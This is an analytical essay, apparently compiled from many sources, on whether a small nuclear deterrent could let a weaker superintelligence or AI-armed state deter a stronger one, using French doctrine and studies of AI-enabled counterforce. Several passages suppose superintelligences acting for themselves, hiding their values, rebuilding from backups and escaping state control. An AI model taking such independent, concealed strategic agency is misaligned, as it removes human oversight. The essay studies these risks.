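# Minimum deterrence by a weaker superintelligence against a stronger one

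## What minimum deterrence is and what the question asks

Minimum deterrence is the claim that a country can deter a much stronger enemy with a small nuclear force, as long as enough of that force would survive an attack to do intolerable harm in return. France and China built their arsenals on versions of this idea. It may also apply to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, including strategy and weapons research. The side with the weaker superintelligence may still be able to deter an attack by threatening intolerable harm. The question is whether it could, and how far behind it could fall before the threat stopped working.

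Nobody has watched two superintelligences confront each other, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from the history of nuclear weapons and from recent research on AI and war, most of which concerns states with unequal AI rather than AI systems with their own aims.

### Punishment, and the force that survives

Deterring an opponent means persuading it not to act. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture text, describes two ways to do this. A country can threaten unacceptable punishment after an attack, or it can convince the attacker that the attack could not succeed without sacrificing far more than the attacker would accept. Minimum deterrence relies on punishment. A small country that could never stop an invading army may still be able to destroy the invader's cities, and an invader that expects to lose more than it gains has reason not to invade. Strategists call harm on that scale "unacceptable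 damage". How much damage is unacceptable depends on what the attacker wants and how badly.

The obvious response to such a threat is to destroy the weapons before anyone can launch them. A first strike is an opening attack, and a second strike is retaliation by whatever survives it. A University of Illinois glossary distinguishes pre-emption, which is striking because an enemy attack is imminent, from preventive attack, which is striking because an enemy attack might become possible later. The preventive motive matters more for AI, because a country with a temporary lead may want to disarm its rival while the lead lasts. "Counterforce" attacks target weapons and command systems, while "countervalue" attacks target cities, food and industry. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats decapitation, a strike on the enemy's leaders and their means of giving orders, as a type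 of counterforce.

An arsenal's ability to survive a first strike therefore matters more than its size. A thousand missiles in silos at known locations may deter less than twenty on submarines that the enemy cannot find. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, stressed that this leaves little room for error. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker probably could not achieve a meaningful victory.

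### Brodie and the Navy's "finite deterrence"

The American strategist Bernard Brodie made most of the argument for minimum deterrence soon after Hiroshima. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work on the bomb, described it as a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that this is true only if the aggressor does not have to fear retaliation. Retaliation does not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even the attacker's belief in a good chance, is enough to deter. He thought it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent and were better prepared to resist them, because that power would still suffer incalculable losses.

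Brodie attached a condition. He noted that one air force can be so superior in numbers and quality that it roams over enemy territory while largely keeping the enemy out of its own. He expected the great powers to develop rockets at unequal speeds, and he allowed that one of them could gain an enormous lead in the effective use of the bomb, at least until its rivals reached a certain common level of technology. So in Brodie's account, surplus bombs give little advantage, but a lead in technology, which a superintelligence would provide, may give a large one.

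A decade later the US Navy turned the idea into a plan. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified documents, traces the plan from a 1957 report by Admiral Roy Johnson's planning group, which based deterrence on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". The group estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. On that estimate, each of the first ten would cause, on average, about three times as many casualties as each of the next ninety, which quickly weakens the case for a large arsenal.

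Paul Backus, a naval commander, coined the term "finite deterrence" in a prize-winning paper of early 1959. The word "finite" suited a plan to threaten a limited list of targets, mainly centres of government and industry. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought that a fleet of about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each was a reasonable estimate of how much was enough, though he did not propose to scrap every bomber and land-based missile. The N.Z. Press Association's *State Of Mutual Intimidation* reports that he told a Senate committee in January 1959 that each superpower could already inflict "unacceptable damage" on the other and that the country could not afford to over-insure. He also valued submarines for giving leaders time, since a president who knows that his missiles will survive does not need to fire them on an ambiguous warning.

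Burke lost to the Air Force, which wanted counterforce, and the first unified American war plan aimed over 3,200 weapons at more than a thousand targets. Burr recounts that a Pentagon study of the period sharply criticised counterforce but also found that minimum deterrence did not pose a credible enough threat. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, rejected finite deterrence in 1961 but argued years later that 400 weapons were enough. The episode shows how few weapons a serious planner could think sufficient, but it concerned voluntary restraint by a rich country against a rough equal. France, with its *dissuasion du faible au fort* (deterrence of the strong by the weak), and China staked their safety on the harder task of deterring a stronger opponent.

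### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Suppose a small country has twenty nuclear missiles on trucks and a large one has two thousand. If the large country holds back merely because the twenty exist and someone might use them, that is existential deterrence. It doesn't require anyone to calculate how many missiles would survive a first strike, and the small country's war plans hardly matter.

Assured retaliation requires more of the small country, which has to hide the trucks, protect the chain of command and rehearse until it can count on launching some missiles after the worst attack the enemy can mount. The term describes what a force can do and doesn't specify how much harm is enough to deter.

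Minimum deterrence is the view that a small country can stop building missiles well short of parity with a large one, because the few that get through would do more harm than the large country will accept.

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two sides can absorb a first strike and still devastate the other. A small country's twenty missiles would not destroy a continental power, but they might still deter it. The country would then have a minimum deterrent without mutual assured destruction.

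Writers blur these lines, sometimes for good reasons. Eurasia Review's *Challenging Minimum Deterrence* reports that James Wood Forsyth and two colleagues, who argued for a small American force in 2010, use "existential deterrence" to mean the basic deterrence on which Brodie built. McNamara's "Assured Destruction" policy of the 1960s resembles minimum deterrence in that it measured the force by the cities and factories it could destroy. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, his staff wanted each of the three branches of the arsenal (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons on its own, and hoped this would answer critics who said a minimum number of weapons would be enough. The difference matters because peace between two superpowers with huge arsenals is weak evidence that twenty missiles would have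 deterred them too.

### What "weaker" can mean

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney requires only that it exceed human abilities in every strategically important domain. Delaney adds that no single threshold is decisive, so a country would not rule the world just because it reached superintelligence a week before its rival. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, and one side can be behind in at least four ways.

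A side may be weaker because its AI reasons less well, or because it has fewer chips and so can run fewer copies of an equally good AI. Its factories may also be too small to build what the AI designs, or it may have started later. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the first two factors when they write that a nation's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Delaney writes that China might obtain the same models as the United States and still fail to compete because it lacks computing power.

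Which side is ahead depends on the task. Suppose state B has stolen a copy of state A's best model, so their AIs reason equally well. A has ten times as many chips and can put ten times as many copies to work on a sensor that finds submarines, so A will probably have the sensor first. But B has bigger shipyards. While A perfects the design, B may launch more submarines and thousands of decoys, and A would then need more sensors than its industry can build.

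A late start is harder to weigh than the other handicaps because its effect depends on the pace of progress. A six-month delay may matter little when AI improves slowly but a great deal when AI systems are improving their own successors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted to an online forum, illustrates the danger with a counterfactual. If the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine at sea, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. In fact, each component arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt.

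The size of a state's nuclear arsenal is also separate from its strength in AI. According to the same essay, Russia has a massive and varied stock of warheads and almost no ability to compete in AI. The gap in AI strength may also be hard to see, leaving each side to guess at the other's capabilities. In 1949 British and American aircraft caught traces of the first Soviet bomb on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects no equivalent way to detect the first deployment of a superintelligence.

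### Two cases to keep apart

In one case, two states each have a superintelligence, and human governments still decide whether to go to war. The threat then relies on a government's familiar fears for its cities, its people and its own survival. Nearly all published analysis, including the work of Hendrycks, Delaney and Pimpale, mainly concerns this case.

In the other case, two superintelligences act for themselves. A threat to burn cities restrains such a system only if it cares about the cities or needs them. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI can spread its hardware widely and restore lost copies from backup, so it might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild unopposed. No human government reasons this way about its population. The argument is speculative and assumes an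 AI that cares far more about the distant future than about present losses. Backups would also help the weaker AI, because its copies could survive a first strike, but a surviving copy deters nobody unless it still controls a weapon.

One case can turn into the other. Delaney notes that if a state fails to control its superintelligence, both the state and its rivals could lose power to it. A deterrent aimed at the state's human leaders would then threaten people who no longer make the decisions.

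### Winning, and winning cheaply

Much writing on AI and power relies on the concept of "decisive strategic advantage", a term that Pimpale traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all its rivals. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which gives an actor a negligible chance of failing to achieve its aims against any adversary, from an *overwhelming* strategic advantage, which lets it achieve them with negligible losses. In his example, the United States might be certain of defeating China and still face some risk to American cities because part of China's nuclear arsenal had survived.

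Minimum deterrence works when the stronger side is sure it would win but would still suffer losses. While it is unsure of winning, fear of defeat helps restrain it. Once it is sure, only the losses it expects can restrain it, so the weaker side puts all its effort into keeping those losses high. If the advantage becomes overwhelming, the stronger side no longer expects such losses and the deterrent fails. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar line between "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance as well.

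Pimpale, by contrast, counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner would plausibly be willing to use it and it defeats retaliation. Under this definition, a working deterrent proves that no decisive advantage exists. Delaney's usage is more helpful here because it allows for cases in which one side has a decisive advantage but is still deterred. The range of such cases depends on the attacker. According to the forum essay, an actor that tolerates losses will strike with a much smaller lead than a democracy that fears for its civilians.

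Even a deterrent that works offers limited protection. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that if the United States lost the AI race and its nuclear deterrent held, it could defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over the South China Sea.

### The judgements to be made

Whether a weaker side has such a deterrent comes down to eight judgements, each of which leans on those before it.

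1. Weigh the damage the weaker side could do against what the stronger side stands to gain. The French general Pierre Gallois made this comparison the basis of deterrence by small powers.
2. Count how much retaliation would arrive. The unit is the arrival probability: the chance that one weapon survives the first strike and passes the defences, given that someone orders the launch.
3. Allow for the attacker's doubt. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, thought that the prospect of even a very few bombs getting through would restrain any sane leader.
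4. Look at the longest trial of the idea, China's small arsenal, which has faced much larger ones since 1964.
5. Compare that with crises in which weak nuclear powers confronted strong ones, including those that went badly for the weak.
6. Estimate the largest capability gap that deterrence can bridge. Much depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the stronger side pays to neutralise one weapon divided by what the weaker side pays to field it. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, illustrates it with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, a ratio of ten in the weaker side's favour. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio falls to a tenth.
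7. Ask whether the stronger side would believe the threat, and whether it could get its way without ever triggering it, for instance through a long series of small demands.
8. Consider whether the weaker side would do better to act before the gap opens, by threatening to sabotage its rival's AI projects.

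## Weighing the damage against the stake: the French rule

Pierre Gallois, an air force colonel who briefed Charles de Gaulle on nuclear strategy in April 1956, gave France its best-known argument that a small arsenal could deter the Soviet Union. Whatever an aggressor wants from its victim has a limited value. In a 1960 book, Gallois wrote that the destruction from a reprisal must at least cancel the benefits the aggressor expected from its attack. French strategists called this proportional deterrence. Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, defines it as the idea that a weak state can deter a strong one if it can do more harm than the strong state would gain from conquering it.

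Gallois argued that France could protect itself with a smaller force than the United States needed, because France was worth less to an attacker. He only had to show that France could do the Soviet Union more harm than conquering France was worth, even if France could not destroy it. De Gaulle adopted the idea as president and said in the early 1960s that deterrence was proportional to the stake.

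### The rule as an inequality

In symbols, an attack does not pay when

p × D > G

G is what the attacker would gain from a successful attack, compared with leaving the weaker side alone. D is the harm that retaliation would do, measured on the same scale. The probability that retaliation arrives, p, combines the chance that someone orders the launch with the chance that the weapons arrive.

Suppose a large state values the conquest of its small neighbour as highly as one of its own major cities. The neighbour has missiles that could destroy ten such cities, and the large state puts the chance of their arriving at 30%. It would expect to lose three cities to gain the equivalent of one, so it has no reason to attack. The break-even probability is the gain divided by the damage (G/D), which here is 10%. If the large state builds defences that cut the chance to 5%, it expects to lose only half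 a city, and the attack is worthwhile. To restore its deterrent, the neighbour would need to threaten more than twenty cities.

Deterrence depends heavily on what the attacker would have without a war. If the large state already gets four-fifths of what it wants through trade, conquest adds only a fifth of a city's value, and a 5% chance of losing ten cities is enough to deter it.

The sum is a simplification. Some missiles might arrive and others fail, and a leader who dreads catastrophe may give a small chance of it more weight than an average would. The attacker's leaders also have to compare cities, territory and prestige on a single scale, and the weaker side can only guess at that scale because it exists only in their minds.

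French writers soon wanted the damage to be more than proportionate to the stake. By 1961 Gallois was calling the losses "incommensurable" with what an aggressor could gain. General André Beaufre wrote in 1963 that the losses should be "disproportionate", and the French defence White Paper of 1972 also described a risk out of proportion to the stake. The inequality suggests one good reason for the change, since the damage must be worth more than twice the stake if retaliation has only an even chance of arriving.

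De Gaulle also used a different standard. In 1964 he argued that since "a man and a country can only die but once", France could deter any aggressor that it could mortally wound, as long as it was resolved to do so and the aggressor believed it. This standard is absolute, so it requires a mortal wound even when the prize is small. Taken literally, it would have required a far larger French force than the proportional standard did.

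### How planners fixed the threshold

Sizing an arsenal requires deciding how much damage is enough. The table lists some answers Western leaders and strategists reached during the Cold War.

| Source of the standard | What the force had to be able to do |
|---|---|
| Gallois | Strike about 30 Soviet cities |
| De Gaulle, December 1961 | Cut the Soviet Union's economic activity by about half |
| De Gaulle, January 1963 | Kill as many Russians as there were French people, about 48 million |
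| Britain's "Moscow criterion" | Destroy Moscow in spite of its defences |
| Robert McNamara, late 1960s | Kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry |
| Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president 1974–81 | Destroy 40% of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals and disorganise the leadership |

De Gaulle's own figures kept changing. In 1956 he told Gallois that France needed only to "tear an arm" off the aggressor. In 1962 he mentioned 20 million deaths, and in 1963 he expected France to be able to kill 40 to 50 million people by 1971. A figure of 80 million is also widely attributed to him.

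The January 1963 standard, a Russian for every French person, is a flawed way to apply Gallois's rule because it measures the damage by what France would lose. An aggressor compares its losses with its own gains, and the Soviet Union's gain from conquering France had no fixed relation to France's population.

McNamara's percentages raise a similar doubt. His staff once calculated that killing 30% of the Soviet population and destroying 75% of its industry would take about 400 equivalent megatons. In a 1966 calculation, killing 22.5% of the population and destroying 52.4% of industrial production reportedly meant destroying 100 cities. The official standard fell over the decade, although there is no obvious reason to think that Soviet leaders had become easier to deter.

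Britain chose a particular city, Moscow, instead of a percentage. The Moscow criterion made D large, because the Soviet state was run from the capital, but it made p smaller, because Moscow had the best defences in the country. Britain's effort to get past them led to Chevaline, a costly warhead programme. France had a larger force than Britain and seems to have depended less on hitting the capital.

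*Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research* (Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood, 2003), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that Britain, France and China each came to regard weapons beyond a certain level as unnecessary. The study called the underlying calculations "fuzzy" and concluded that each country had made a virtue of what it could afford. It also reported a growing belief, including among Chinese military planners, that the United States would not risk losing even one city.

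Estimates of "enough" therefore run from one city to about a hundred. Some of that spread makes sense, because the threshold should rise with the stake. A government might back out of a distant quarrel to save one city but accept terrible losses in a war for its own survival. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting. But much of the spread reflects guesswork and budgets, so nobody can apply one of these Cold War figures to a new kind of opponent.

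In the 1970s some French officials also began to doubt whether population was the right thing to threaten, because the Soviet Union might shelter its people and its leaders might not care enough about them to be deterred. Damage to the economy would be harder to recover from. Giscard later said he had refused to set targets as a percentage of the Soviet population, partly on ethical grounds. It is unclear how much the war plans changed.

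### What the early French force could do

In *Unfit for purpose*, Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe argue that until at least 1974 France could not carry out the threat its leaders were making. Its first nuclear force consisted of 36 Mirage IV bombers, which began to go on alert in 1964. The air force's northern route from Cambrai to Moscow was about 1,650 miles long. The bomber carried enough fuel for at most 860 miles, and refuelling in the air added only about 300, so it could not reach Moscow. A year after the bomber entered service, improved Soviet anti-aircraft missiles forced its crews to plan for low-altitude attacks, which halved its range.

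The bombs were also too small for de Gaulle's stated aims, which implied 30 to 60 million deaths. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that one bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a city such as Moscow, Kiev or Leningrad. If all 36 aircraft had reached different cities and each had killed 130,000 people, the total would have been under 5 million, and only nine of the aircraft could take off at once.

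Senior French officers knew about many of these problems. A 1959 air force note estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to overcome Soviet air defences alone. In 1961 General André Puget, the head of the armed forces, told the prime minister that the Mirage force had no deterrent value at the national level. By 1972 France also had 18 missiles in silos, but British intelligence thought a Soviet first strike would very probably destroy them all.

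Others have rated the force more highly. General Lucien Poirier, one of the main French nuclear strategists, wrote that by 1970 France could kill 14 to 18 million Soviet citizens with a 50% probability of success. In the inequality, that is an expected loss of 7 to 9 million. McGeorge Bundy dismissed the planned French force in 1962 as a danger to everyone, including the French, but in 1988 he wrote that by 1969 it had been comparable to Britain's. De Gaulle was extremely confident that some of the bombers would get through.

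Gallois's rule also offers a partial defence of the force. Pelopidas and Philippe judge the force against de Gaulle's aim of threatening tens of millions of deaths, but proportional deterrence might have required far fewer. The loss of a few Soviet cities closer to France than Moscow could still have outweighed what France was worth to the Soviet Union. But this defence works only if some of the aircraft would have survived a first strike, and Pelopidas and Philippe point out that even Gallois thought survival essential. The critics' argument is stronger on that point, at least for the period before France could keep a missile submarine at sea all the time.

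The Soviet Union never attacked France, but this is poor evidence that the French bombers deterred it, because the United States was also committed to defending Western Europe. De Gaulle partly counted on that commitment. In a note of May 1963 he wrote that a French nuclear strike might eventually trigger an American one, and he told a minister that the French force was "the starter". A Soviet leader who believed this had to include some of the damage from American weapons in D. A force too weak to deter an attack on its own may still do so if it could draw in a powerful ally.

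France came much closer to its original aim around 1980, when it became able to threaten roughly as many people as lived in France. By then it had 82 one-megaton warheads available on submarines and land-based missiles. In 1974 an American analyst had calculated that about 85 such warheads could cover the fifty main cities of the western Soviet Union, which held 46 million people and 40 to 50% of Soviet industry.

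### Strict sufficiency and the increase of 2026

French leaders used the same reasoning to decide when to stop building. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* explains their principle of "strict sufficiency", under which France sizes its forces to inflict damage that any aggressor would find unacceptable, and seeks neither parity nor superiority.

After the Cold War, the principle allowed deep cuts. According to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, the French stockpile fell from over 540 warheads to about 290. President Jacques Chirac dismantled the land-based missiles and closed the plants that produced nuclear material for weapons. Nicolas Sarkozy later set a ceiling of 300 warheads, which his successor François Hollande kept.

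On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in France's nuclear arsenal since 1992 in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026). The first reason he gave was that rivals' defences were improving, and he also cited the rise of regional powers, the risk that adversaries would coordinate and the dangers of proliferation. He denied that France was entering an arms race and said it did not need an arsenal equal in size to its rivals', but France would stop publishing the number of its warheads. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, reports that European partners welcomed the speech and that it preserved a relative political consensus in France, despite strong criticism beforehand.

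France can enlarge its arsenal and still follow Gallois's rule. If a rival's new defences halve the chance that each warhead gets through, France needs 580 warheads to deliver as many as it could previously deliver with 290. The size of a minimum deterrent therefore depends on how well the enemy can stop the weapons fired at it, but not on how many weapons the enemy has. A more capable AI might help the stronger side most by improving those defences.

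Defences were only part of the reason for the decision. CSIS suggests that Paris also wanted more warheads to reassure European allies used to American ideas about deterrence. The inequality cannot be used to calculate how many warheads this political purpose requires.

Commentators disagree about whether strict sufficiency survives. Fried notes that the phrase was missing from official language and suggests the principle may be eroding quietly. CSIS thinks Macron kept the principle and dropped only the fixed ceiling. The French Ministère des Armées lists five features of the country's deterrence, starting with "powerful and responsible", while Fried's own list of five starts with strict sufficiency. The CSIS reading fits Macron's stated reasons better, but because the numbers are now secret, outsiders will find it hard to check whether France has stopped at what it needs.

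Macron also changed the language about damage. Fried, drawing on the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, reports that Macron promised damage from which an enemy would not recover, and did not use the established phrase "unacceptable damage" or mention targeting "centres of power". What counts as unacceptable damage varies with the stake, whereas preventing recovery is a more absolute test that resembles de Gaulle's mortal wound. It is also much harder to meet against an opponent that could rebuild itself from stored copies.

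### When the prize is the whole future

Gallois was considering the conquest of one country. A war between superintelligences, or between states armed with them, might decide who controls everything afterwards, including resources that nobody can yet use. If G is that large, the loss of several cities might not outweigh it, even for a government that cared deeply about them.

But a huge prize also gives the attacker more to lose. If retaliation could destroy the attacker's prospects, the damage D grows along with the gain G, and deterrence can still work. The danger is greatest when the attacker hopes to gain the whole future while risking only part of what it has now.

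G also depends on what the stronger side expects to get without fighting. Suppose it values control of the whole future at 100. If it expects to share the future equally with its rival, a successful attack would raise its value from 50 to 100, so G is 50. If it expects to get 95 without fighting, G is only 5.

The second expectation is plausible when the stronger side is growing much faster. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories while Russia, without AI of its own, loses its economic influence and eventually its political stability. The essay argues that a rich state can outgrow and outlast such a rival without having to defeat it in war, much as the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. Attacking the rival would risk a great deal for little gain.

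In that case, the weaker side's deterrent would be easier to maintain but less useful, because its weapons could prevent a war without preventing its decline. The essay concludes that nuclear weapons mainly provide time, which helps only a state that can use it to improve its own AI and protect its arsenal.

All this assumes that the stronger side's lead will last. If the stronger side expects its rival to catch up, leaving it alone means accepting an equal share later, or perhaps a smaller one. G then rises sharply, which strengthens the motive for a preventive attack. That motive could therefore differ greatly between two pairs of superintelligences with the same gap today, depending on whether the gap is widening or closing.

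### When the target can rebuild

D should count lasting loss to the attacker, which may be much smaller than the physical destruction if a superintelligence can restore itself from backups. Dispersed hardware also limits the destruction, because the weaker side would have trouble hitting all of it.

An attacker with backups is still vulnerable. A stored copy needs chips, electricity and a way to maintain both, and if the war destroyed most of the industry that the system relies on, rebuilding might take years. That delay would matter more if a third superintelligence stood ready to exploit the damage. A French general, Guy Méry, argued similarly in 1977 that French retaliation would leave either superpower dangerously weak compared with the other. Without a third party, a patient system that had eliminated its only rival could take its time rebuilding.

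The table combines the two effects. The whole future is still worth 100, and retaliation has a 50% chance of arriving, so the expected loss is half of D. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the attack itself would succeed.

| | Retaliation would destroy 90 (D = 90) | Retaliation would destroy 1 (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side expects an equal share if it waits (G = 50) | Expected loss 45: the attack narrowly pays | Expected loss 0.5: the attack pays |
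| The stronger side expects to outgrow its rival (G = 5) | Expected loss 45: the attack does not pay | Expected loss 0.5: the attack pays |

When retaliation would do lasting harm, a better arsenal can be enough to deter an attack. With an equal share at stake, the weaker side could deter the attack by raising its retaliation's chance of arrival from 50% to 56%. But if the target would lose only 1, even certain retaliation would not outweigh the smaller gain of 5. The stronger side has less to gain from attacking as it outgrows its rival, but that gain would have to fall below 1 before such a weak threat could deter it.

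Human governments are likely to be much closer to the left-hand column, since no backup can restore a dead population. That could change a little as AI takes over the economy. In a comment below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author warned that a state may have less reason to protect its civilians once it no longer needs their labour, especially if its leaders are safe. The author thought this was more likely to encourage reckless bargaining than deliberate nuclear war, although such bargaining could still end in nuclear war.

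A weaker superintelligence facing a rival with good backups would have to look for targets that are hard to replace, as French officials considered doing in the 1970s. These might be chip factories, power supplies or something the rival values for its own sake. The weaker superintelligence could also try to reduce G by making itself less valuable to capture, for instance by preparing to erase the models and wreck the factories that an attacker hoped to take. That would not discourage an attacker that only wanted to eliminate the weaker superintelligence.

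Both approaches require the weaker side to know what its opponent values. De Gaulle could assume that Soviet leaders valued Moscow, their industry and their own hold on power, even if he could not say how much. An AI system might not value any of those things, and it would have good reason to hide what it did value.

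## Counting how much retaliation would arrive

A stronger AI could help an attacker by lowering p, the chance in Gallois's inequality that retaliation arrives. It could destroy the weapons, cut the command system or intercept the missiles, the three routes Lalwani listed for 80,000 Hours.

She and Winter-Levy, who also wrote about the question for *Foreign Affairs*, think AI probably won't make these methods reliable enough for a leader to risk an attack. Pimpale is less confident, and argues that by the mid-2030s a state with a large AI lead could combine all three methods.

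Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* assumes an AI that automates most office work and programming but is not necessarily superintelligent, so a rival with a superintelligence might be more dangerous than the one he describes. But he expects research to speed up only until it has to wait for physical experiments, and a superintelligence would have to wait for those too.

### Pimpale's six requirements

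Pimpale lists six things an attacker must achieve at the same time. One is to suppress "launch on warning", the practice of firing back when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands.

| What the attacker must do | What this changes | How AI could help, according to Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Whether missiles leave before they are hit | Cyber operations could confuse or delay the defender, but fast-arriving missiles already exist |
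| Find and destroy submarines | Survival | Greatly, through satellites and underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Survival | Satellites could find launchers that have left their bases |
| Destroy all silos | Survival | More accurate missiles |
| Intercept the surviving missiles | Passage through defences | Greatly, through cheaper interceptors |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | The attacker's reluctance | Greatly, through accurate weapons that kill fewer people |

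He thinks all of these have always been physically possible but have cost too much together. He expects AI to cut the cost.

Overcoming the taboo on using nuclear weapons first makes an attack easier to order but does not reduce the retaliation. Pimpale estimates that small, precise warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons might together threaten mobile nuclear forces without nuclear first use, which would avoid the taboo. A superintelligence acting for itself might not share the taboo.

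### Destroying the weapons

Missiles in silos are the easiest weapons to find but the hardest to destroy. Pimpale cites a 2006 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who calculated that a first strike on Russia's forces at low alert would need 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. They doubted that Russia could launch its missiles in time, since its leaders would probably need at least 15 minutes to understand the warning and respond.

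A country can save its silo missiles by launching them on warning, but it may then start a war over a false alarm. Late in the Cold War, the US national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski received a call at night reporting hundreds of incoming missiles. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a second call that the alarm was false. Pimpale suspects most governments would wait for at least one explosion before launching everything.

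Mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, survive by hiding. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI might make the area that an attacker has to search and bomb orders of magnitude smaller. But Lalwani pointed out that the trucks can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, and travel among decoys on roads covered with netting. None of these measures requires advanced AI.

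Pimpale agrees that tunnels and decoys would help and that a defender could build them fairly quickly. His main worry is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations. Lalwani describes hiding that mostly happens in a crisis, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A weaker side could improve its trucks' chances of surviving by keeping more of them on the move every day, but this would cause more accidents and cost more money.

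Submarines are the hardest to find. Winter-Levy explained that the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An AI could combine sonar, magnetic sensors, and satellite radar scans for faint wakes on the surface. The attacker would still have to find every submarine at the same moment, while the defender jammed its sensors or played recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years.

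Pimpale proposes much the same sensors but in far greater numbers. Large fleets of radar satellites would look for wakes, and laser satellites would look for submarines at depths down to about 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to follow it. A surprise attacker would have fewer submarines to find at sea, because most countries keep only some of their missile submarines there in peacetime and the attacker can bomb the others in port.

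The disagreement is therefore about whether greater scale can overcome physical limits. Winter-Levy's case is stronger for sensors like today's, because Pimpale's plan relies on drones that nobody has yet built in the necessary numbers. But Winter-Levy accepts that an AI might invent a method nobody can foresee, and that a very fast advance could leave the defender no time to respond.

History offers some support to each. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that the US Navy could track almost all of them. Winter-Levy says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land, but accepts that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt.

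AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. If so, the weaker side might need only enough AI to produce convincing false signals. No one knows whether such signals would fool a much more capable AI.

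### Cutting the command system

A surviving missile has no deterrent value if it cannot receive a launch order. According to Lalwani, the American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy noted that AI helps little against these bunkers because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them.

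He told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems. An attacker might blind the warning sensors or block a launch order. But it could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender might mistake a failed test for the start of a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another possibility, that autonomous weapons could strike command centres unusually quickly.

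Pimpale thinks such attacks would mostly delay retaliation. He considers communication links to submarines and trucks vulnerable but thinks a well-prepared country could keep in touch with its silos. Killing a country's leaders would also cause a delay, perhaps ten minutes by his rough guess, while someone confirmed that they were dead and took over. Winter-Levy also thinks a cyberattack might delay retaliation.

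A ten-minute delay matters much more for a silo, which the attacker may destroy in that time, than for an undetected submarine, whose crew can still fire the next day.

Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reports that in most accounts Perimeter passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff did not respond, though Winter-Levy described it as a means of automatic retaliation. Pimpale writes that the Soviet Union considered full automation but rejected it as too dangerous.

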